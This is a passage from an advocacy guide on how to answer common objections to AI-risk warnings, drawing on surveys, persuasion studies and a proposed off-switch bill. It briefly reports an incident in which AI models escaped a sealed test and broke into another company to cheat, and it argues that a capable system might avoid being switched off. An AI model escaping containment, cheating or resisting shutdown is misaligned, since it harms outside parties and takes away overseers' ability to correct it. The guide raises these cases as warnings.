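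This seems to contradict the doorstep experiments, in which arguments alone had no effect, but the studies differ. The people who talked to the chatbot were paid, the main results were measured immediately, and many of the 707 issues were ones people feel less strongly about than immigration. An AI also has no life of its own to tell stories about, so it may be bad at deep canvassing.

An advocate can't copy the chatbot's method either. With the fact-heavy instructions, one model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, while a person with a minute has room for perhaps three. The model was also less accurate when it used more facts, with 62% of its claims holding up, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make facts up, and this didn't make it more persuasive. So an advocate has no reason to exaggerate for the sake of persuasion.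 A couple of solid facts, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are probably better than a list.

### Why people reject the warning

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons of the 31.2% who disagreed that time:

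| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| It's science fiction | 2.9% |

Respondents could give more than one reason. The percentages cover only those who disagreed, so the 36% who cited other problems were about 11% of the whole sample. The science fiction objection, which advocates spend a lot of effort answering, hardly came up. The answers are three years old, so people may raise different objections now.

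### "There are bigger problems"

> AI risk doesn't have to come before climate change or the cost of living. I'm asking for safety tests while companies are still building these systems, because afterwards may be too late.

The Center's statement may have provoked this objection by putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people criticized the comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that these critics might still support action on AI. An advocate can therefore argue for action without making the comparison.

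An advocate can cite an open letter from July 2026 as evidence that the matter is urgent. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, warning that AI is developing faster than people's ability to understand, oversee or control it. 5 Calls is a site that helps people phone their representatives, and the campaign group ControlAI helped write the page, so the page isn't a neutral source.

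A sceptic could reply that every campaigner calls their request small, and that a legislature has limited time each year. Both points are true, so the advocate has to argue that AI deserves some of that time.

### "It isn't dangerous yet"

One person in the 2023 survey couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another said AI was just "taking information and rewriting it". An advocate can now answer with something that happened:

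> Today's AI probably can't wipe us out. But this July, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test and broke into another company to cheat, and companies are building more capable models.

Rethink Priorities noticed that many people reasoned that because AI isn't dangerous yet, we needn't worry now. That follows only if AI won't become dangerous soon, or if people will have time to react when it does. A good follow-up is to ask, "What would you need to see before you'd want to start?" The listener may name something that has already happened.

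The sceptic can still say that people noticed the break-in and stopped it, which is some evidence that we will have time to react. Safety methods may also improve along with the models.

If somebody says AI won't kill everyone, the advocate can agree that it might not, and say that permanently losing the power to overrule AI would be a disaster even if everybody survived.

### "It only predicts words"

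> It does produce words, but some of those words are commands that computers carry out. That's how an AI can break into a company without a body.

The objection is partly right, because a language model does produce text one piece at a time. But developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and connect them to software that runs the commands the models write. The July break-in is again the best example.

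Words can also affect people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 and a professional canvassing firm each tried to persuade people by text to give money to charity. The share who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI. So an AI that needed people's help could ask for it.

None of this shows that a model has goals of its own. A sceptic can accept that words are powerful but say that the danger comes from giving a text generator access to things it shouldn't touch, and that the remedy is to take away the access. The advocate can agree that this would help, then return to why a system might pursue something its makers didn't intend.

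### "Just switch it off"

Some people in the 2023 survey thought AI could do only what people programmed it to do. One admitted to not fully understanding AI and didn't see why the computer running it "cannot just be shut off". This is a sensible question, and a good answer begins by agreeing:

> We can, if we notice in time and can reach every copy. A bill in Congress would make companies keep a working off switch, and I'd like it to pass.

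The bill is the AI Kill Switch Act. According to 5 Calls, it has support from both parties and would require companies to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or fully shut down their models. Companies would also have to report serious safety incidents and submit systems for testing before release.

The advocate should add that a capable system pursuing the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, though the July break-in isn't an example of that.

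A sceptic could say that the most capable models need buildings full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and easy to unplug. This is a good point about today's systems, but it weakens if smaller computers can run dangerous models, or if hospitals and banks depend on a system so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off.

### "China will build it anyway"

> If nobody can control it, China can't either, so both countries have a reason to agree on limits. And we can test our own systems without waiting for China.

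*Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a PauseAI gathering, says the group wants a treaty between the United States and China to halt work on the most advanced AI. Voters may be open to such a treaty. The vast majority of people in the New York survey supported international treaties limiting AI, as did most of the conservative men in Engagious's groups.

But public support in America doesn't show that China would sign, or that either country could catch the other cheating. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one doing something harmless. The first sentence of the answer also will persuade only a listener who already accepts that nobody could control the system. A government that thinks it could control the system will still want to build it first.

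The advocate should concede that a pause by one country alone could let another country take the lead. Safety tests are less likely to do this because they needn't stop development, though they could slow it.

### Who has to prove what

When a listener says "Prove it", some advocates answer that the companies should have to prove AI is safe. They compare AI to medicine, since few people would take an untested drug just because it hadn't killed anybody yet.

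An advocate who asks for a precaution doesn't have to prove that the harm will happen. Suppose a house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire each year, a fire would cost £200,000, and a smoke alarm would prevent a quarter of the damage. The alarm saves £50 a year on average, so it's worth buying for £20 even though the house will probably never burn.

The same reply doesn't help somebody who has just said that AI will probably kill us. That is a prediction, and whoever makes it should give the listener evidence for it. Saying that the companies must disprove it would be a dodge.

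The argument can also justify too much, because if the possible loss is big enough, even a tiny probability of it will seem to justify almost any precaution. Delay also does harm, as it does to a patient waiting for a new drug. A drug company knows roughly what a trial has to measure, but nobody has a test that could show a superhuman AI to be safe. Demanding proof of safety may therefore amount to demanding a ban, and an advocate who wants a ban should say so.

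Sometimes an objection is true, and the advocate should concede it. AI does help with medical research, nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, and the July break-in did limited damage. The Center for AI Safety advises people not to pretend they have all the answers. Conceding may make the advocate somewhat less persuasive, since estimates tended to fall when people in the AI Impacts polls saw counterarguments. But a listener who knows an objection is true will trust the advocate less for denying it.

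One guide recommends a bad way to agree, which is to tell people who think AI is a hoax that they're on the same side, because a hoax should be stopped too. Somebody who thinks AI doesn't work has no reason to want a treaty on it, and may drop the cause once a chatbot impresses them.

### The request

People who talk to strangers about AI report that the hardest pushback comes from those who think nothing can change. Advocates can answer them with a specific request. The Manhattan volunteer asked for a vote. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* page helps people find their representatives and send them a personal message, and 5 Calls provides a script for a phone call.

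The best evidence on asking for action comes from causes other than AI risk. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and submitting the form. In two experiments, the people asked were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral.

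The approach that changed opinions most did the least for signing:

| What the AI was told to do | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Combine all the approaches | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Start with a small commitment and build on it | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The researchers found no link between how much a version of the conversation changed opinions and how many extra signatures it produced. They tested only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link. But the chatbots mostly increased signing among people who already supported the cause, while they mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't.

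This means a listener who agrees early doesn't need more arguments. An advocate would do better to ask, "Could you ring your representative tomorrow at lunch? Here's the number." A listener who disagrees probably needs the conversation more than the phone number. These participants were paid, though, and signing a petition is easier than making a phone call.

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to hear about AI risk and then counted how many contacted a politician. Battiston and colleagues came closest with their petitions on AI and jobs, but they couldn't tell which message the signers had read.

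The campaign group ControlAI reported in its review of 2025 that people had sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, and a later page on its site gives a figure of over 195,000. These totals show that people acted, but not what persuaded them or how many would have written anyway.

Each message may also achieve little. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers won over five to ten parliamentarians, roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By contrast, ControlAI says that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, though those who agree to a briefing may already be sympathetic. Legislators' staff say they pay more attention to messages that constituents write themselves than to form letters, so an advocate should probably ask for two sentences in the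 person's own words.
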